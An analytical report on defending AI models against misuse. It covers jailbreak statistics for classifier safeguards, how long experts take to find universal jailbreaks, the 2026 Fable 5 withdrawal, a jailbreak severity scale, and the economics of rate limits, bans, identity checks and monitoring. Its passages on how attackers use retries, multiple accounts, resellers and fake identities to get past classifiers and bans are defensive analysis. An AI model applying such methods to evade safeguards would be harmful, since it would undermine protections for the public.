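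The like-for-like drop in refusals is about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design to 0.05% with their final one. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original study, which gives a nearly eightfold drop. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it, and it counts every exchange they would have refused, including any harmful ones.

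Heavy users can notice even a 0.05% block rate. If blocks fell at random, someone who made 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of being blocked at least once, by the same formula that gives the attacker's chances. In practice, blocks fall mostly on people who ask about biology or chemistry. Most blocks probably affect harmless users. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If 50 of the blocked exchanges are real attacks, 99% of the blocks are false positives. One flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, which is a reason to look for patterns across many exchanges.

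### How strong the evidence of improvement is

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by nearly three-quarters from the first design to the last, from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand queries, but the second figure is based on a single vulnerability. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate per thousand queries is 0.010 to 0.032 for the first design (13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries) and 0.0001 to 0.028 for the last (one in 198,000). The two intervals overlap for most of their length.

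Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison of the counts is useful. If both designs were equally robust, chance would favour the production-grade system at least this strongly about 15% of the time, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. Chance would produce a gap that large in their favour only about 4.5% of the time. The data therefore support the move to exchange classifiers in general better than they support the final design over the two before it.

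These calculations treat the queries as independent, which they weren't, so the intervals are too narrow. The 198,000 attempts on the production-grade system took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so many were probably automated variations on the same idea. Participants also learned from earlier attempts, and one person with a good method could have found several of the 13 vulnerabilities.

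The tests also changed between designs. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Practice and a bigger prize should have helped participants find more vulnerabilities, but the lower payments may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions, which still counted as high-risk. The published counts don't show which effect was larger.

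No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade in 569,000 queries. But according to a footnote in the study, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. This is more worrying for a defender than any of the statistical problems above. Cunningham and colleagues report no similar expert success against the production-grade system, but they don't say how much effort experts put into attacking it.

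### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own specialists attack AI safeguards and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests between 2024 and 2025 of two leading systems released six months apart. On biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The expert only had to find and apply a public attack for the first system, but the second required a new one. The institute credits this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers, along with better safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

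Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute chose them to illustrate progress in one of the most heavily defended domains. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives figures for other cases. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, because its developer had concentrated on protecting against biological misuse. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness, so a company can't expect a more capable model to have better safeguards without separate work.

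Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and the institute's experts often know a great deal. For one round of biological safeguard tests, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so they could test parts of the system separately. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. But the figures measure only the time to find an attack. The institute found that its universal jailbreaks, once found, extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

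In 2026, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from separate tests by outside experts, but OpenAI already knew about those attacks.

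Since then, some companies' safeguards have withstood longer searches. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the four organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even with feedback from each stage. But OpenAI's own automated searches, which could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new techniques for getting the model to help develop cyberattacks. One part of that effort used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI added protections against these techniques, but expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind.

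## What one bypass is worth to an attacker

Whether a jailbreak is worth six hours of expert work depends on what the attacker can do with the answers. Some harms require only one answer, while others require a long series of answers, nearly all of them correct.

### One answer or twenty

The clearest cases where a single answer could do serious harm are in cybersecurity. If a model finds an unknown, critical flaw in software that millions of computers run, an attacker could do great damage with that answer even if the jailbreak never works again. One answer is less likely to be enough for a weapon that someone has to design, build and test, because the work may raise new questions for weeks, and one missing or wrong answer can stop it.

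Suppose a project needs 20 answers and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The attacker would need a 96.6% chance at each answer to have a 50% chance of getting all 20, and a 99.5% chance at each to have a 90% chance of getting them all.

How much this protects the defender depends on why answers are missing. An attacker can see a refusal and try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001. The attacker then needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of getting one answer. Getting all 20 with the same probability takes about 25,900 attempts if the attacker moves on to the next question as soon as each answer arrives. Twenty answers therefore take only about 11 times as many attempts as one, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over a long series.

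A wrong answer is harder for the attacker to deal with than a refusal, because the attacker may not notice it and so may not try again. If each of the 20 answers has a 10% chance of being wrong and the attacker can't tell which ones are, the chance that all 20 are right stays at 12%, no matter how many times the attacker retries after refusals.

Some answers are also much harder to get than others. If an attacker has a 99% chance of getting each of 19 of the 20 answers and a 10% chance of getting the last, the average is about 95%, but the chance of getting all 20 is only 8%. A defender can therefore gain a lot by guarding the few answers a project can't succeed without. This works only if the attacker can't find those answers in a textbook or reach the same goal another way.

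### One discovery for every request

A universal jailbreak removes most of the protection that comes from needing many answers. The 12% figure assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently. If a single technique has a 90% chance of working on all 20 requests and otherwise works on none, the attacker's chance of getting the full set is 90%. Most real techniques fall between these two cases. In the first public test of Constitutional Classifiers, for example, far more reports succeeded on the easiest question than on the hardest.

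Reuse also spreads the cost of the search. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 (FAR.AI found none cheaper for Claude Fable 5). One person using it for 20 answers would pay $700 per answer. If 100 people each used it for 20 answers, the cost would fall to $7 per answer, and 99 of them would need no skill at finding jailbreaks.

A technique can reach such people in several ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that many people who find jailbreaks post them on the social network X, and that a malicious finder might sell one on a black market. They also cite reporting that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking techniques. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.) A test of how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak therefore measures only the first attacker's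 effort.

### How jailbreaks damage the answers

Attacks that get past a classifier often make the model work in an awkward way, which can make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with two attacks of a type that had beaten the earlier Constitutional Classifiers. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, and let it reason before answering. It got 74.2% right when used normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

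Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. The loss compounds when a project needs several correct answers. If five independent answers were each right as often as in this test, all five would be right 22% of the time without an attack, 0.35% under the first attack and 2.8% under the second.

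An attacker without expertise is poorly equipped to spot a model's mistakes, because a model can write a wrong answer as fluently and confidently as a right one. An expert may spot them but has less need of the model. Asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer helps if the errors are random, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time.

The attacker can also test an answer by acting on it. In cybersecurity this is often quick, since code that doesn't work usually fails at once and the attacker can ask for another version. Testing a step in a biological or chemical weapons project can take materials and weeks of work, and a failure may not reveal which answer was wrong. Damaged answers therefore probably protect better against these weapons than against hacking.

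Developers can't count on jailbreaks to damage a model's ability, though. The damage from the two attacks differed by almost 17 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues took this as a sign that attackers could find others that preserve more of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute's experts seem to have done so, since their universal jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy very little. Even a damaging jailbreak becomes more useful as models improve, because a very capable model that loses a third of its ability may still outperform an older model at full ability.

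### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute about the value of one bypass took a widely used model offline for nearly three weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on June 11, according to news reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

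The next evening, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

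The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Politico's sources said Amodei had argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

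Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made the same argument in public. The company said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied the rule to every company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, went further. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post, because the prompts asked for things that defenders need (quoted in Ma, *'It's not a jailbreak'*, 2026). She had read the findings, but she got them from Anthropic.

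Officials may have had other reasons for concern. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. The UK AI Security Institute had also found a separate jailbreak for Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had needed hours to develop this jailbreak for single messages and days to extend it to agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the institute's work had contributed to the order.

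### What the bypass turned out to be worth

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also describes a case, left out of the first statement, in which Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

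Anthropic classed the behaviour as routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only out of caution. That reading is generous, because the list Anthropic published in July of what the classifiers were for puts developing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should block. So the safeguards seem to have partly failed, but an attacker who used that failure would have gained almost nothing that weaker models didn't already offer. Officials who looked at the failure and a company that looked at how little it helped attackers could reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

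The evidence on uplift came mostly from Anthropic, which had the most to lose if the bypass was found to be serious. The government's order gave no specific details. Neither side could appeal to an agreed standard or an independent grader, so the decision was based on a series of phone calls.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker could still get through by retrying, but Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If the bypass really was minor, users are putting up with those extra blocks for a very small reduction in risk.

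The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter, as reported, doesn't define how serious a future jailbreak would have to be for him to do so.

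### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the withdrawal, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common measure. In July, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what the attacker gains, and two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

| Axis | A high score means | A low score means |
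|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and tasks | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

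The four scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two examples: a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and getting a model to reproduce a harmless example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

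The draft covers both kinds of harm described above. Breadth matters most for long projects, since a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover every step. For single-answer harms, graders can raise the total if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they can never lower it. Anthropic's example is a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Damaged answers reduce the capability gain if only some outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out.

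The right score for a best-of-N attack's ease of weaponization is less clear, and two graders could reasonably disagree about it. The attack needs many retries, which should lower the score. But a program can make the retries unattended, and Anthropic defines this axis by human effort, which should raise the score.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's three hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds it that month, when no other tool can. In the third, a jailbroken model does the same thing today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is then zero, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, lower than in the other two cases.

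By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right, however easy it was to find or use. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute in June by itself, but it would have narrowed it to the testable question of whether other available models could do the same work. Under the scale, a jailbreak also becomes less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the total danger has risen.

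### Who should do the grading

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The article supports having a common scale but warns that CVSS scores don't reflect where a flaw is or whether anyone is exploiting it. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines. Anthropic's four axes, as first outlined in June, similarly omit where the jailbroken model is deployed. A jailbreak would get the same score on a customer service chatbot as on an agent that controls a company's live systems, where it could do far more damage.

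CNAS had proposed four axes of its own a few days before Anthropic's outline. Three roughly match Anthropic's and cover how many requests a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the output is and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak lasts for a single message, a conversation or an agent's long task. CNAS also wants government bodies to reproduce each reported attack and try it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. In June, that would have given officials their own evidence on whether Fable 5 had added anything.

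A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to understate their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want versions for other kinds of harm, but they argue that companies have an incentive to play down what testers find because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert now and eventually having a third party receive and grade all reports. Resilient Cyber also objects to companies owning the scale used to rate their products, though its author has an interest too, having helped found a rival scoring project and suggested it as a home for the work.

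Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a shared scale could stop one company from calling a jailbreak critical while another dismisses it. The companies would still set the rules for grading their own models.

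## Rate limits, account bans and identity checks

Many of the attacks described so far took hundreds or thousands of attempts, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can control how many attempts a person gets. A *rate limit* caps the requests an account can make per hour or day, and a ban ends them altogether. An identity check, such as asking for a passport, makes it harder to open another account. These controls depend on one another, since a ban achieves little if a new account takes a minute to open, and identity checks do little unless the company also bans people.

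### What a rate limit buys

An attacker's total number of attempts is the rate limit per account multiplied by the number of accounts and the time spent. Suppose each account can make 100 requests a day and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The attacker then needs about 6,900 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, which would take about ten weeks with one account or a day with 70.

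A rate limit alone therefore mainly delays an attacker. The delay helps if the attacker has a deadline, since someone with one account and one week would have only a 7% chance of success. It also gives the company more time to notice the attack. But a patient attacker can wait, and an attacker with many accounts can avoid the delay by spreading attempts across them.

Cutting the number of attempts also lowers the success rate less than one might expect when success follows a power law. In the best-of-N experiment, a limit of 1,000 attempts per request instead of 10,000 would have lowered the success rate against GPT-4o by just 15 percentage points. A company cannot set the limit very low, because many paying customers run programs that send thousands of legitimate requests a day.

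Rate limits do more good where each request adds a little harm, because halving the number of requests then roughly halves the damage. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that cybercrime works this way. Criminals can already hire hackers, so a model that isn't far better than those hackers does harm mainly by making hacking cheaper. The essay suggests that keeping cybercrime requests below about 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, whereas even a few hundred requests for help with a biological weapon could be too many.

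### The race between success and a ban

A ban changes the attacker's problem because each failure can now cost them the account. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban, and P the chance that an account succeeds before the company bans it. The first attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability (1 − s)(1 − b) it fails without a ban, and the attacker is back where they started, with the same chance P as before. So P = s + (1 − s)(1 − b)P, which gives:

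P = s/(s + b − sb)

As an illustration, suppose each attempt has a 0.01% chance of succeeding (s = 0.0001) and a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned (b = 0.01). The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned (P) is then about 1%. If the company never banned anyone, the same attacker would be certain to succeed eventually.

If the attacker has a hundred accounts and the company can't link them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^100, or 63%. This is the basic formula with accounts in place of attempts. On average the attacker needs 1/P accounts, or about 101. They still need 10,000 attempts on average, the same as without bans, but now they also have to pay for new accounts.

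At $10 per account, the expected bill is about $1,010, which many individuals could afford. At $1,000 per account it is about $101,000, which would stop most individuals but not a government. The table shows how the bill changes with s and b.

| Success chance s (illustrative) | Ban chance b after a failure | Chance that one account succeeds | Expected accounts | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
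|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 1,001 | $10,010 | $1,001,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 101 | $1,010 | $101,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 11 | $110 | $11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 2 | $20 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 92% | 1.1 | $11 | $1,100 |

The expected number of accounts an attacker needs is close to 1 + b/s. When a ban is much more likely than a success (b is much larger than s), a company can therefore raise the attacker's spending on accounts tenfold by making bans ten times as likely, successes a tenth as likely or accounts ten times as expensive. It can choose whichever is cheapest or hurts ordinary users least.

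The formula assumes that the ban takes effect at once. If staff take a day to review a flagged account, the attacker can keep trying during that day. Another 1,000 attempts before the ban would raise each account's chance of success from 1% to about 10%, and the attacker would then need about 10 accounts on average instead of 101. A limit of 100 requests a day would keep the chance to 2% and the expected number of accounts to about 51. A rate limit that would only delay a lone attack can therefore make bans several times more effective. Pausing any user with many requests awaiting review, as Redwood suggests, could also limit the attempts made before a ban.

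### What has to be true for bans to work

Bans can cancel most of the attacker's advantage if the company can see the attempts and flags the failed ones, new identities are scarce, and the attacker can't search for a bypass elsewhere. Each of these conditions fails at least some of the time.

A company sees every request as it arrives, but its staff can later investigate only what it has kept, and some business customers pay for services that keep nothing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require some data retention, along with information about the account and the institution behind it. Resellers also hide who is sending requests. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands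 of messages with Claude within days. If the company bans such an account, the reseller loses it, but each customer can go to another reseller.

A failed attempt gets an account flagged only if it looks suspicious. If a failed attempt is as likely to cause a ban as an attempt is to succeed, the account has an even chance of succeeding before it is banned, as in the fourth row of the table. Some dangerous work never looks suspicious enough to be flagged. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely without interference from its biological classifier. The company had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and this research could lead to new medicines as well as new poisons. Anthropic couldn't have determined the researchers' intentions from the text alone, and it eventually banned their accounts for using Claude from a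 region it doesn't serve.

The condition about searching elsewhere matters most for skilled attackers. Someone who has already developed a jailbreak on another model or copied one from the internet may start with a 1 in 10 chance of success instead of 1 in 10,000. Bans hinder repeated attempts, so they do little against this attacker, who will probably need only one account (last row of the table).

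An attacker with many accounts can also find a bypass by searching on the AI provider's own service. Anthropic reports that an AI company, unnamed in this case, tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to make Claude reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, but the company then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked.

### How scarce new identities are

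The best evidence on the supply of accounts comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is legitimate with permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it accuses several Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. It disclosed the first campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a later letter to US lawmakers about Alibaba, and Anthropic's September report adds more.

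| Company, according to Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | about 24,000 | over 16 million | disclosed in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | ten days |

One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. With the illustrative chances used above, an attacker with that many accounts would get about 198 successes. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic also counted 273 accounts in a ten-day campaign by the Chinese developer Zhipu, so a serious operation doesn't always need thousands.

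These figures measure how easily an organisation can get accounts, not how easily it can get help with a weapon. Most distillation requests look harmless one at a time, so each is probably much less likely to lead to a ban than a request about a pathogen. The companies involved also have staff and money, and less to fear from US prosecutors than a would-be terrorist living in the United States.

A biological case is closer to the threat that worries safeguard designers. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the requests to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, and Anthropic banned every account associated with it. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered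 to new identities. In this case the classifier gave more protection than the ban. It had blocked every exchange linked to the original requests, but after the ban Claude gave editorial help with write-ups of the research.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has studied the Chinese resale market, doubts that this will make identities scarce. She reports that resellers' suppliers can replace a banned account within hours, and that people in poorer countries can be recruited to pass checks in person. As a precedent, she cites a black market where iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, taken for the digital identity project Worldcoin, sold for less than $30 each. If an identity that worked for an AI service cost the same, 101 accounts would cost about $3,000. The comparison is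 rough, because a scan taken for one check may not pass another.

Uren goes further and expects the market to adapt to any government restriction short of an outright ban, because there is so much money in it. That seems right for ordinary accounts, which resellers can supply in bulk and share between customers, but they may not be able to supply accounts with special access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected organisations, though it may have missed some. Using a reseller is also risky for buyers who need secrecy. Qian points out that the reseller's server handles every request and answer, and that resellers may sell what they collect.

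### Redwood's proposal for dangerous biology knowledge

Redwood's essay, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models, proposes a way to let people use a model's dangerous biology knowledge without having to make its refusals perfect. The developer would leave biological data, especially on virology and synthetic biology, out of its main model's training. It would then train a separate version on that data and offer that version through a service with much stricter conditions.

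A customer would have to submit identification such as a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several AI monitors, built differently so that one trick wouldn't fool them all, would rate each exchange, and human experts would review the most suspicious. Anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism, or trying to jailbreak the model, would lose access permanently. The company would report suspected bioterrorists to the FBI and might also sue them. It might also temporarily suspend their close associates.

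The monitors wouldn't have to be very reliable. Suppose people can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, and a skilled attacker's harmful request has just a 5% chance of being among them. If the project needs 100 requests, the company would still catch the attacker 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). The need for many answers is a strong protection when any one request can end the project, but only a modest obstacle when failed requests have no consequences.

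Redwood considers the objection that more than 200 people might attempt an attack. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Redwood proposes tracking the number of open investigations and, if there are more than three, either shutting down the service or making the monitoring much more reliable. The calculation supports this, because if attackers came one after another, the chance that any of the first four would get through is only about 2.3%. But the count includes only attackers who are caught, so those who get through don't raise it.

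False identities are a more serious problem. If answers arrive before anyone reviews them, someone with several accounts can keep the answers already received and continue after each ban. Reviewers would catch about five of 100 requests, so the person would need about six accounts, which would cost about $6,000 at $1,000 each. The 99.4% figure depends on a ban stopping the person and not just the account, which is why Redwood wants passport checks and prosecution.

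The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection. If half of attackers had a method that the monitors never caught and the other half faced a 10% chance per request, the average would still be 5%, but about half of all attackers would finish. Redwood would look for such methods by having several expert teams attack the system, with time to practise on a mock-up. The service would pass only if a team making a moderate number of varied requests, perhaps 50, would almost certainly be caught.

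Redwood acknowledges that the answer changes if an attacker needs only a few very good replies. At a 5% detection rate, an attacker who needs 30 requests gets caught about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for ten requests and 5% for one. Redwood thought a few replies probably wouldn't help much with bioterrorism but wasn't sure. That assumption becomes harder to defend as models become better than human experts at parts of biology.

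### Trusted access in 2026

AI companies have since adopted parts of this plan. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two programmes that let vetted security teams and life scientists apply for advanced capabilities. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as the public Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, so the company can keep strict classifiers for the public and still serve researchers whose work those classifiers would hinder.

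In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI summed up its approach to cybersecurity: "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems. Individuals and companies can apply.

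A thief can avoid an identity check by stealing an account that has already passed it. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI has made accounts in its cyber programme harder to steal. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have needed a passkey tied to a physical device since September 1, as well as a government ID check, so a stolen password is no longer enough. IT Brief New Zealand adds that members without the passkey go back to default access instead of losing their accounts.

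OpenAI vets organisations for biology access. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to show that the research fits the institution's mission. The institution must also have controls against misuse by its own staff, with a named person in charge, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must cover third parties' costs if someone uses their credentials to break the terms. A university or drug company with a real research record is much harder to fake than a person. It also has a reason to supervise its staff, because one employee's misuse could end access for every colleague.

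Companies haven't adopted Redwood's higher price. In June, eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* listed the same price for both models, $50 per million tokens of output. At that price, the output from 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $500, and at five times the price it would cost only $2,500. Redwood meant the higher price mainly to discourage unnecessary use and pay for monitoring. It would add little protection against attackers if there were already a good identity check.

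### What the checks cost ordinary users

Identity checks and monitoring reduce the privacy of everyone subject to them. The company holds identity documents that a thief could steal, and strangers may read exchanges about unpublished research. Anthropic keeps exchanges with Mythos models for 30 days by default. It is developing a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which should reduce the privacy problem for large organisations. Redwood would rather people came to expect no more privacy for requests to powerful models than for emails to a contractor. It concedes that privacy objections could block its plan to counter cybercrime, which would monitor the main service rather than a specialised one.

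People who never use the service can suffer too. Qian warns that someone whose face or documents are used to open a fraudulent account may later have their identity linked to financial fraud or deepfakes. If a company reports such an account, the police may start by investigating the wrong person.

Other people lose access altogether. OpenAI's biology programme, for example, has no route for independent scientists without an institution. Its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, launched in April 2026 with customers such as Amgen and Moderna (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026), and only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could use it (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*). By June, eligible organisations worldwide could apply, even without an enterprise account (Tarre, *OpenAI updates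 GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

Blocking whole countries excludes far more people. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people on Chinese social media often complain of being suspended from Claude without warning. Those users were breaking Anthropic's rules, but most of the customers Qian describes are students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want a better tool. Their purchases sustain a resale market that a dangerous buyer can also use. A strict check on everyone therefore creates a large demand for false identities, whereas most people would have no reason to buy one if the check applied only to the most dangerous capabilities.

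## Detecting attack patterns and patching after a bypass

Account bans work only if the company can tell whom to ban. A single flag is too little evidence for a ban, because most flags fall on harmless users, but ignoring flags would let an attacker keep trying. Batch-level monitoring lets the company consider an attacker's failures together, and a long run of flagged failures is much stronger evidence than any one of them. The company can also learn from the failures which weakness to repair.

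### From a flag to a decision

Monitoring starts with logging the text, account and time of each exchange that a classifier flags. Software then links exchanges that seem related, for example because they come from the same account or have similar wording. A model or a person reviews the most suspicious groups, and the company decides whether to watch an account, restrict it, ban it or report its owner to the police.

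Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much linking helps by comparing judging each prompt alone with judging a user on up to 30 of that user's most suspicious prompts. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Linking raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller classifier they had trained on similar attacks. False positives increased for every detector when harmful users' histories also contained many harmless requests.

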